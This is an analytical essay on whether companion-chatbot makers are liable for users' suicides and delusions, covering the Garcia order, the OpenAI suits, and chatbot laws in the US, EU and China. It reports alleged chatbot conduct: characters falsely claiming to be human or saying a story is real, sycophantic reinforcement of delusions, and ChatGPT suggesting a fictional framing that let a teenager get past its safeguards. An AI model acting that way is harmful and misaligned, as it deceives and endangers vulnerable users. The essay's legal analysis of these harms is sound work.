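The judges in *James* also distinguished the physical form of a work from the ideas in it. If a game cartridge catches fire, the owner can sue over a defective product, but product liability does not cover a murder that the game's story inspires. The Ninth Circuit had made the same distinction in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a case about a guidebook whose readers ate poisonous mushrooms. That court wrote that the paper and print of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, but the ideas and expression are not.

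Some courts have treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them as instruments, much like a compass. A chatbot is hard to classify because it produces fiction like an author and responds to its user like an instrument.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Families who sue over chatbots usually claim both negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, they must show that the company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a foreseeable injury. Under strict liability, a careful company can still lose if its product was defective. Only the strict liability claim requires the chatbot to be a "product". Bexis (2023), a legal blogger who defends a narrow definition of that term, cites the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for the rule that commercial services are not products.

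Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under one, the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. This test is easier to apply to a chair that collapses than to a companion character, because the public has had only a few years to form expectations of such characters, and one of them is that a character will pretend.

Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. The plaintiff usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design, a specific change that was feasible at the time and would have reduced the danger without an unacceptable effect on the product's price or usefulness. Florida, whose law governed the claims over Sewell Setzer's death, relies mainly on the consumer expectations test. California allows either test, and once a plaintiff shows that the design caused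 the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, which helps the families suing OpenAI there.

A well-designed product can still be defective if it lacks a necessary warning. The plaintiff must then show that a warning would have changed what happened, which is difficult for someone who never reads warnings. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* predicts that such claims will matter more for AI than they have for social media, and lists the reinforcement of delusions among the dangers plaintiffs will raise.

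Every claim also requires causation. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, lists injury, causation and feasible alternative design as traditional principles that still limit these lawsuits. Causation may well be the hardest for families to prove, because researchers cannot yet say whether chatbots cause psychosis or only worsen it.

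### A character that tells the truth when asked

A court applying the risk-utility test needs a specific change to weigh. A plaintiff might propose that whenever a user asks whether the story or the character is real, the character must step out of the story and say that it is an AI and the events are invented.

Suppose an app has 10 million users, and 200,000 of them ask in one year. Nearly all are playing, but 2,000 sincerely do not know. If the answer interrupts each of the other 198,000 for ten seconds, players are mildly irritated for a total of 550 hours. If it prevents one death or hospital admission for every 1,000 sincere askers, it prevents two a year. If it is a hundred times less effective, it prevents one in fifty years, while players are interrupted almost ten million times for a total of 27,500 hours. Most jurors would probably still find the interruptions justified.

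These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how often a truthful answer helps. But they illustrate why this change is a better candidate than a ban on role-play, which would take the story away from every player. The company also would not have to work out who is sincere, because everyone who asks would get the same answer.

Character.AI could reasonably object that the change would need a separate program to catch the question, because models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. That program would sometimes interrupt a scene in which one character asks another whether their love is real. The company could also point out that it already displayed a notice that everything its characters say is made up, though that notice helps it less if the character insisted on the opposite.

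A family that won this argument would still have to prove that the change would have saved the person who died. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly asked Gemini whether he was in a role-play and got a false answer, so his family could argue that a true answer would have stopped the story in August 2025. Google could respond that he later returned to the story after at least a dozen reminders. Setzer doesn't ask this question in his published messages, so his family would have had to propose a different design, such as a character that left its role when he spoke of suicide.

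### Fragile users, misuse and inherent danger

Courts have long dealt with unusually susceptible customers in cases about allergies. In general, a maker has to warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it, and the number can be smaller when the reaction is severe. The maker doesn't have to account for a reaction that almost nobody has. OpenAI estimates that only a tiny share of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that share is more than half a million people. Courts haven't settled whether the share or the number should count.

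The "eggshell skull" rule also protects fragile people. A defendant who is liable for an injury has to pay for the full harm, even if a sturdier person would have suffered less. But the rule does not help a plaintiff prove that the company was at fault.

What a user has told the company may matter more than how rare the condition is. A restaurant that serves shellfish to an allergic customer has much less excuse if he told the waiter about his allergy. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder who had shared his delusions with ChatGPT. If his account is accurate, OpenAI's system had received evidence of his condition, regardless of what the company could have known when he signed up.

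Companies can also argue that the user misused the product, as OpenAI did in November 2025 in its answer to the lawsuit over 16-year-old Adam Raine's suicide. It blamed his death at least partly on misuse and on unauthorised, unintended and unforeseeable use. OpenAI's terms required parental consent for users under 18, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT.

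Misuse is normally a full defence only when the maker could not have foreseen it. Otherwise a jury may assign part of the blame to the user and reduce the damages. OpenAI's term prohibiting self-harm therefore partly weakens its defence, because companies usually prohibit only uses they have thought of. The argument about safeguards is stronger in principle, since no maker can stop every determined user. But The New York Times reported that Raine got around the safeguards by saying his requests were for a story, an idea ChatGPT had given him. A company that offers help with fiction can foresee that some users will present a real intention as fiction, particularly if its chatbot suggests doing so.

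Courts do not call good whisky defective just because the distiller could have left out the alcohol, since the danger of drunkenness is part of the product's nature. The maker of a companion app could argue that immersion is just as much a part of a story. However, this rule traditionally covers dangers that ordinary customers already understand, and far fewer people know that a chatbot story may strengthen a delusion than know that whisky makes people drunk. The argument also covers only what the product needs in order to work, and a romance can be absorbing without a character that denies being software to someone who sincerely wants to know.

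### The *Garcia* order

The fullest ruling on a companion character is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, and the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before either side gathered evidence. Judge Anne Conway let almost all of Garcia's claims proceed. When deciding such a request, a judge must take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and determine whether they would support a legal claim.

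Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that it sold a service and that courts do not treat ideas or words as products. Conway largely accepted the second point, citing *James* among other cases. But she noted that a Florida court had treated the Lyft app as a product in a crash case because the injured person blamed the driver's distraction on the app's design rather than on any idea it expressed. She concluded that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it.

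She classed sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. She reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these alleged defects. This reasoning is open to question. An age check might have kept Setzer off the service, but a reporting button would have done little for him, because he did not want to report anything.

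The finding on foreseeable risk is narrow. In Florida, a defendant who takes custody and control of a person can have a duty to prevent that person's suicide. Garcia conceded that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. She pointed to the company's control over its app, but cited no authority for treating that as enough. Conway relied instead on a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk, and is in a position to control it, must take reasonable precautions. Garcia had repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers, partly because Google employees had worried in 2021 that people would read too much into a chatbot's words. Conway concluded that the defendants owed a duty if those allegations were true, but she did not find that they were true. Worrying about misplaced trust also falls short of foreseeing a suicide.

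The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces Character Technologies' comparison of the case to dismissed suits over music, films, television and video games. Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the characters' output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on a separate opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI.

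Conway let Garcia's failure-to-warn claim proceed because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger. Conway also allowed the deceptive practices claim, which rested partly on allegations that characters insisted they were human when asked. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the claims against Google continue on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product and knowingly assisted the company.

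The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that no appeals court reviewed the order. Other judges may find its reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. The settlement is not an admission of fault, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost and publicity of a trial.

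Lawyers are already reading more into the order than it contains. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes it as emphasising harm from the way the system interacted with users, including "reinforcement loops", but Conway's own list of design complaints was more modest. Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain gave a description closer to what Conway decided. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* quotes Jain describing the ruling as recognising a grieving mother's right of access to the courts.

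### Where a persona falls

Conway's distinction is harder to apply to a persona than to an age check. A rough test is whether a lawyer could prove the defect without reading any messages to the jury. She could for a missing age check, an unlimited session, or a memory feature that retains the plot but not a user's disclosure of suicidal thoughts, but not for the character's request that Setzer come home, which was dangerous only because of what the words meant in that conversation.

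Most features of a persona fall between these examples. Conway counted human mannerisms as design, but some of those mannerisms are words, such as the "Uhm" a character says to seem nervous. They look like design because the company allegedly built them into every character, whatever the subject. Similarly, a chatbot trained to deny being an AI does so only in words, but an engineer could measure that habit across thousands of conversations and change it with one instruction.

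Plaintiffs now describe a chatbot's general way of talking as a design choice. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes a complaint alleging that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "to never say no" and to treat every premise as worth exploring. Calling sycophancy a design choice is plausible if it came from a training reward that affected replies on every subject, but proving that it caused a particular injury would still require the user's chat messages.

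Evidence that makes a persona look more like design can also make it look more like speech. A character that the company writes itself is clearly its design, but it is also its creative work, as a novelist's heroine is. When a user requests the persona, part of the expression is the user's own. When a persona emerges without a request, nobody at the company chose its words. This weakens the company's claim to be expressing itself, but it also makes it harder for the plaintiff to identify the design choice behind the persona.

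A workable compromise would treat a company's general rules for its characters as design and the content of a particular story as expression. A rule that characters answer truthfully when users ask what they are would be design, because it applies to every character and doesn't change the plot. A ban on characters speaking of joining a lover after death would regulate a theme that novelists and composers have used for centuries. The ban might save more lives, but a court would have much more reason to hesitate over it.

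### The free-speech dispute

Eric Goldman, a law professor, thinks no such compromise can work. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he calls the line between defects in an app and ideas within it "illusory". He argues that designing an app is itself expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also thinks strings of words are speech by definition, and that Conway should have asked who was speaking.

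He is right that words are normally speech, and Conway's doubt on that point may be the part of her order least likely to last. *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, which Libertarian Guide republished, notes that her own opinion refers to the chatbot's output as expression. The article still accepts the line she drew for product claims, because that line allowed claims about age checks and content controls without making the company liable for the conversations themselves.

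Goldman's example of age checks is also less convincing now. He argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking them, because the First Amendment prohibits the government from requiring them online. In June 2025, a month after Conway's order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on websites with sexual material harmful to minors. The ruling does not settle whether the government can require age checks for chatbots in general, but such a requirement is now possible.

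The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, supported an immediate appeal in *Garcia* and argued that AI speech is still speech. Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar, had made a fuller case in 2023 with Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson. They accepted that a chatbot has no rights of its own, but argued that the First Amendment should protect its output because of the rights of the people who build it and, more importantly, its users' rights to receive and create speech.

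That argument suits role-play well, because the user is both audience and co-author. But a reader's right to a frightening story does not obviously include a right to a false answer when she asks whether it is fiction. As Daniel Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, protected speech can still lead to liability, and the law has long punished some kinds of falsehood. A character can claim to be human in an agreed game without deceiving anyone, but when a customer sincerely asks, the same claim is a false statement about the product she is paying for.

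Critics of liability worry that companies will respond to lawsuits by restricting their chatbots too heavily. Discussing libel in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, Volokh acknowledged that allowing any claims over AI output will lead to many more, whether or not they have merit. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and predicts that broad liability will make developers limit what their models can say. Users would then lose dark fiction, frank conversation and perhaps some of the comfort that people in distress report getting from chatbots. This is a good reason for courts to demand a specific alternative design that leaves most stories intact, but a weaker reason to reject every claim, since a company with no liability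 would have less incentive to correct even faults that are cheap to fix.

An article in Lawfare proposes that courts treat AI as a product when it exposes society to a risk of grave and widespread harm. Judges would then not have to decide whether a chatbot's "Uhm" is design. But product status would depend on how serious the danger is, and by that test a dangerous bestselling book could count as a product too.

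### The cases still in progress

On 3 February 2026 a judge coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). They include the suits brought by Raine's family and by Allan Brooks, the man who believed he had discovered a formula. OpenAI supported coordination and Raine's father opposed it. Coordination saves judges from deciding the same questions repeatedly and reduces the risk of conflicting rulings, but it does not determine who was at fault.

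The group had about two dozen cases in July, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes families still waiting to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

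These cases may not resolve the question of personas. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be coordinated blamed persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking and constant availability. Only the mannerisms are directly part of a persona, and several plaintiffs had conversations that were not role-play. Mathias Habib, the 15-year-old in the Lebanese family's case, for example, discussed philosophy with ChatGPT.

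The April 2026 ruling in *Lyons* was procedural as well. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly endorsed his belief that his family was spying on him. Adams's estate sued in state court, and Emily Lyons sued in federal court on behalf of Soelberg's estate. *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, from Courthouse News, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the federal case because it overlapped with the state one.

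Seeborg's reasoning still bears on foreseeability. He wrote that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way. OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. It now makes a similar argument in a case over a shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

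No jury is reported to have decided whether a chatbot caused a suicide or a psychotic episode, and no ruling has appeared on Google's request to dismiss the Gavalas case. The nearest verdict came in March 2026, when a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), a Los Angeles Superior Court judge had earlier rejected strict product liability claims against social media platforms but let negligence claims continue. Families suing over chatbots may therefore be able to win on negligence even if a court decides that a chatbot isn't a product.

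The comparison with social media has limits. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) lists infinite scroll and notification timing among the defects in the Meta litigation, and suggests that the equivalent fault in a chatbot could be the lack of a refusal mechanism. But infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, whereas a chatbot has to process the user's words before it can refuse. A jury could therefore fault infinite scroll without judging anyone's speech, which would be harder to do with a character's replies.

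### How much of *Watters* survives

Unlike a rulebook, which is the same for every reader, a chatbot receives one person's messages, including any signs of distress, and can adjust its replies. The Dungeon Master in Dungeons & Dragons could do this too, but was usually a friend of the players and not an employee of TSR, the game's publisher. A chatbot's maker supplies both the rules and the system that applies them in conversation with the user.

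| Reason for rejecting the claim in *Watters* | How well it fits a chatbot |
|---|---|
| The maker could not check every customer's mind | Well when a user signs up, less well after weeks of messages |
| Only ending sales would protect every fragile person | Poorly, because a chatbot can respond differently to one user |
| The materials never mentioned suicide | Poorly when the user or the chatbot wrote about it openly |
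| The boy's mother had not foreseen his death | Poorly when the company received messages that the family never saw |
| Nothing showed that the maker knew of a danger | Fairly well for 2022, poorly after the warnings of the next three years |
| Strict liability does not cover words or pictures | Well for the story, less well for age checks and memory |
| Suicide usually breaks the chain of causation | Fairly well, with exceptions that may apply |

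Companies can most reasonably defend the first row. A company can receive a message without understanding it, and even a good detector of psychosis would raise many false alarms. *Watters* still protects a company that could not have distinguished a user in danger from the many who were playing, but it offers much less protection to one whose systems had repeatedly flagged the same user, as Google's allegedly did with Gavalas.

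The court's reasoning on causation in *Watters* may hold up better than its reasoning on foreseeability. The insanity exception seems to fit a user who died while delusional, but it traditionally requires that the defendant's negligence caused the insanity. A family would then have to prove that the chatbot made the person psychotic, and no study has established that chatbots cause psychosis. The available evidence would help the family more if a court also accepted proof that the chatbot had worsened an existing psychosis. The exception would not cover suicidal users who were not psychotic. Their families would have to persuade a court that a suicide does not break the chain of causation if the company could foresee it and had a practical chance to prevent it.

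## What the rules for companion chatbots assume

Courts usually consider a chatbot after somebody has died or fallen ill, but legislators can require safeguards beforehand. Since November 2025, several have done so for companion chatbots. Their laws rarely mention foreseeability or separability, but the definitions and triggers imply a view of both. Requiring a suicide protocol implies that some users will be suicidal and that a character can stay on sale if the protocol is in place. When a law instead withholds a kind of character from children, it implies that no safeguard would protect them well enough.

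### Which chatbots the American laws cover

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. California's first such law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot by its capabilities, as any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help. People also use ChatGPT and Gemini for other purposes, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, concludes that both can be companion chatbots. The analysis also interprets SB 243 as applying only to platforms that offer several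 chatbots, which might exclude Replika, where each user has one companion. A court may well reject that interpretation because it would leave out one of the best-known companion apps.

New York's definition depends more on design. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions unprompted, and keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A system must do all three. The law also excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so Google could argue that Gemini falls outside it. Because of the second criterion, a general assistant would move closer to being regulated as a companion if it started asking frightened users whether they feel safe, even though that would be a sensible precaution.

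Only California exempts video game characters, and only those that can talk about nothing but the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. The exemption assumes that limiting the topics removes the danger, which is doubtful for the sea story with Ilse, the navigator. If Ilse belonged to a video game, a player could still tell her, "I'm making the crossing tonight," because the crossing is part of the game. Ilse could not step out of the story to ask whether the player was safe, because a character that can discuss self-harm loses the exemption. New York's rules would cover a game character with all three features.

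### What the companies have to do

Both states require a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires reasonable efforts to detect and address such expressions and to refer the user to crisis services. California's protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicide content and refer the user to a hotline or text line, and operators must publish its details.

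Neither law requires the chatbot to stay out of the story after it makes a crisis referral. A reply that encouraged suicide would be hard to reconcile with California's protocol, but a chatbot that gave a hotline number and then resumed an ordinary romance might comply. From July 2027, companies must also report to California how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year, and a referral that the next message undermined will count the same as one that led to a phone call.

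The states differ more on reminders. New York requires operators to notify every user at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice must state that the user is not communicating with a human, according to Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026). California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. It requires reminders every three hours, which also suggest a break, only for users the operator knows are minors.

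New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while California lets a person injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a court counted every missed reminder as a violation, a company that missed two a day for a month would owe one injured teenager about $60,000. SB 243 also leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that complies with it can still face the negligence and product liability claims that families already bring.

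### A reminder that agrees with the story

If New York's law had been in force in September 2025 and had applied to Jonathan Gavalas, who lived in Florida, he would have received a notice at the start of a six-hour conversation saying that he was not communicating with a human. He would have received another after three hours and perhaps a third at the end.

He already believed that Xia was an AI. In the story the complaint describes, Xia was a captive superintelligence, so the notice would not have contradicted it. Neither would California's wording for minors, that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". More frequent notices would only have repeated something he accepted.

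The laws address the mistake of taking a chatbot for a person, which few users make. Only a notice that no agents were following Gavalas and that Gemini could not look up a licence plate would have contradicted his story, and neither state requires one. He might have taken even that notice as part of the plot, but it would at least have addressed what he believed.

### Europe's ban and its new liability law

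The European Union's AI Act has no chapter on companion chatbots, but Article 5 bans certain AI practices. The bans have applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. One ban covers AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

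A company can break the second ban unintentionally, because it covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The Act's preamble limits this where the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. Foreseeability is therefore part of the test, in line with the Act's wider concern with foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities by steering them towards expensive medical products or harmful behaviour. A companion character that keeps a psychotic user talking by confirming his delusions is close to that example, although a regulator would still have to show that the system exploited his condition rather than merely failed to detect it.

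The word "disability" is difficult because the Act takes its meaning from another EU law, which refers to long-term physical, mental, intellectual or sensory impairments. That definition probably covers someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years, but it may not cover someone three weeks into a first episode or in a suicidal crisis that lasts a day. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whom chatbots seemed to have made worse were in their first episode, so the ban may not cover the people who may need it most.

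The new Product Liability Directive addresses the problem through compensation. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury, two points that are still disputed in American courts or unclear in engineering standards. The directive applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, though an older chatbot can be covered if its maker later modifies it substantially, for example through a software update.

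A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which according to the preamble includes some misuse and the predictable behaviour of groups such as children. They must also consider the specific needs of the users for whom the product is intended. That would help someone harmed by an app sold for mental health support, but a companion app sold to the general public is not intended for people with psychosis. Lawyers for a harmed user with psychosis would have to rely on foreseeable use, and OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis would be useful evidence.

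The injured person does not have to propose a reasonable alternative design or prove carelessness. A company can still escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has excluded that defence. The defence would be hard to argue for a character launched in 2027, given the tests and court cases of recent years. Causation can still be difficult to prove, but courts must presume it if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person has shown that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

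The argument over words also arises in Europe. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product after it advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours. The writer had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. No court has decided whether a chatbot character's remarks are also information. A maker could argue that they are, even if the chatbot itself is software. The claimant could answer that the software composed the remarks for one user in response to his messages, which no newspaper does.

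### China's rules on emotional interaction

China has the most detailed rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025, and five government bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the final rules, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Work assistants and question-answering services are excluded unless they provide such interaction, so a general assistant that behaves like a companion could be covered.

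Several of the duties concern the conversation itself. Providers must not cater excessively to users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. This is close to a ban on sycophancy, which the New York and California laws do not mention. Providers also must not aim to replace social contact or control users' psychology. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the interaction to keep them there, which would rule out a character that pleads with the user not to log off.

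Providers must also watch for users at risk. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the service must display a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, saying that AI generates the replies. It must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. If a user shows extreme emotion, the service must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening situation, such as a suicide attempt, or faces a heavy financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect at registration.

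The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa has published in a full Japanese translation (2026), does not, and a provider can apparently intervene with software alone. The change spares companies the cost of employing people to answer at any hour, but it also removes the most direct way to end a story in which every warning has become part of the fiction.

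Contacting a relative has some of the same advantages. An alert to Gavalas's father, who knew nothing of the missions, might have changed a great deal. But Gemini had allegedly described him as a foreign intelligence asset, and if he had arrived knowing about the secret chats, that would have seemed to confirm it. The alert might still have been worth sending, because a relative who visits, unlike a pop-up, can call a doctor.

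In *Value Embedding and Procedural Defence* (2026), Xin compares China's draft with the two American laws. She argues that American regulation assumes a rational user who chooses the relationship and bears the consequences, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China recognises that users are vulnerable. The contrast is broadly right for adults, but China's penalties are mild. Latham & Watkins give the maximum fine as 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, for a violation that endangers life and health and has harmful consequences. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which a large company would fear much more than a fine.

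### Safeguards for adults, prohibitions for children

New York's law and SB 243 let companies offer the persona to everyone but require safeguards. China does the same for adults, but it bars providers from offering minors virtual relatives, partners or other intimate relationships. The ban reflects a judgement that the hazard can't be separated from the use for minors, because removing the character's affection would make it a different product.

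The draft would have allowed minors to use emotional companions with a guardian's consent and prohibited services that imitated an elderly user's relatives. The final version tightened the rule for minors, who may not have virtual romantic partners. It replaced the prohibition for the elderly with guidance and warnings, so an elderly user may talk to an imitation of a relative, including a dead spouse.

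California has moved in the same direction without going as far. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the bill. According to its title, as listed in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it amends the part of SB 243 that contains the reminders and the suicide protocol. Legislators did not pass it as an urgency measure, so it cannot take effect before January 2027, and SB 243's original duties still apply in December 2026.

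SB 1119 could unintentionally protect some adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections designed for minors. A company might choose the second option to avoid age checks. The time limits would then also apply to an adult having a psychotic episode, although parental alerts would make little sense for older adults.

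### The adult who never mentions suicide

The man writing a spy serial with Marta is an adult who believes that agents are watching him from a van. He is not suicidal and has no diagnosis. The rules would do little for him during the conversation.

| Law | What would trigger protection | What he would receive |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Talk of suicide or self-harm, being a known minor, or a chatbot that a reasonable person would take for human | Probably nothing |
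| New York | Use of a covered companion, or talk of suicide or self-harm | Notices that Marta is not human |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation, or exploitation of a listed vulnerability | No help in the chat, though regulators might act |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defective product that injures him | Compensation afterwards, if he can prove his case |
| China | Extreme emotion, dependence, long use or danger to life | Reminders about time and AI, and calming content if the service notices his fear |

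China's rules come closest, but a provider could implement them badly. The chatbot, speaking as Marta, might calm the user by promising that her people have the street covered. He would feel better, but he would also have one more reason to believe the story about the van. The rules also require the chatbot to encourage him to seek help, and Marta could do that by telling him to call his handler. A useful rule would have to require the calming reply to come from outside the story.

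The California Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1988 has a section on "chatbot psychosis", with OpenAI's figures and the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues described, but the bill applies only to statements that reasonably indicate an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. As the bill stood in April 2026, a first such statement would trigger a warning, and a second within 72 hours would stop the chatbot until a human moderator had read the exchange in context.

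The bill might have helped Gavalas. Google's systems allegedly flagged his messages 38 times in five weeks, so at least one three-day period must have contained four or more flags. If two of those had met the bill's definition, the conversation would have stopped and a person would have had to read it. The bill would not have helped the man with the van, because he has not threatened anyone, and by the time he does, his delusion may be firmly established.

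Dong and Wang (2026), in *Precise Regulation of AI Human-Like Interaction Services and Its Realisation*, criticise China's final rules for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups and propose adding mental state. The criticism is fair, but the proposal is hard to carry out. Asking about mental state at registration would miss many of the people concerned, and continuous screening would mean companies inferring psychiatric conditions from private conversations, often wrongly. Legislators have a good reason to prefer age, which a company can check once and which does not change from week to week.

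They could avoid the difficulty by regulating what characters do instead of classifying users. One rule could require any character to answer truthfully when a user asks whether the story is real. Another could prohibit characters from falsely claiming to have checked a real licence plate, address or person. Neither would require a company to know the user's age or state of mind, and most stories could continue under both. The second would also cover users who never ask whether they are in a game, though it would not have stopped Marta from suggesting that the van might have a ladder.
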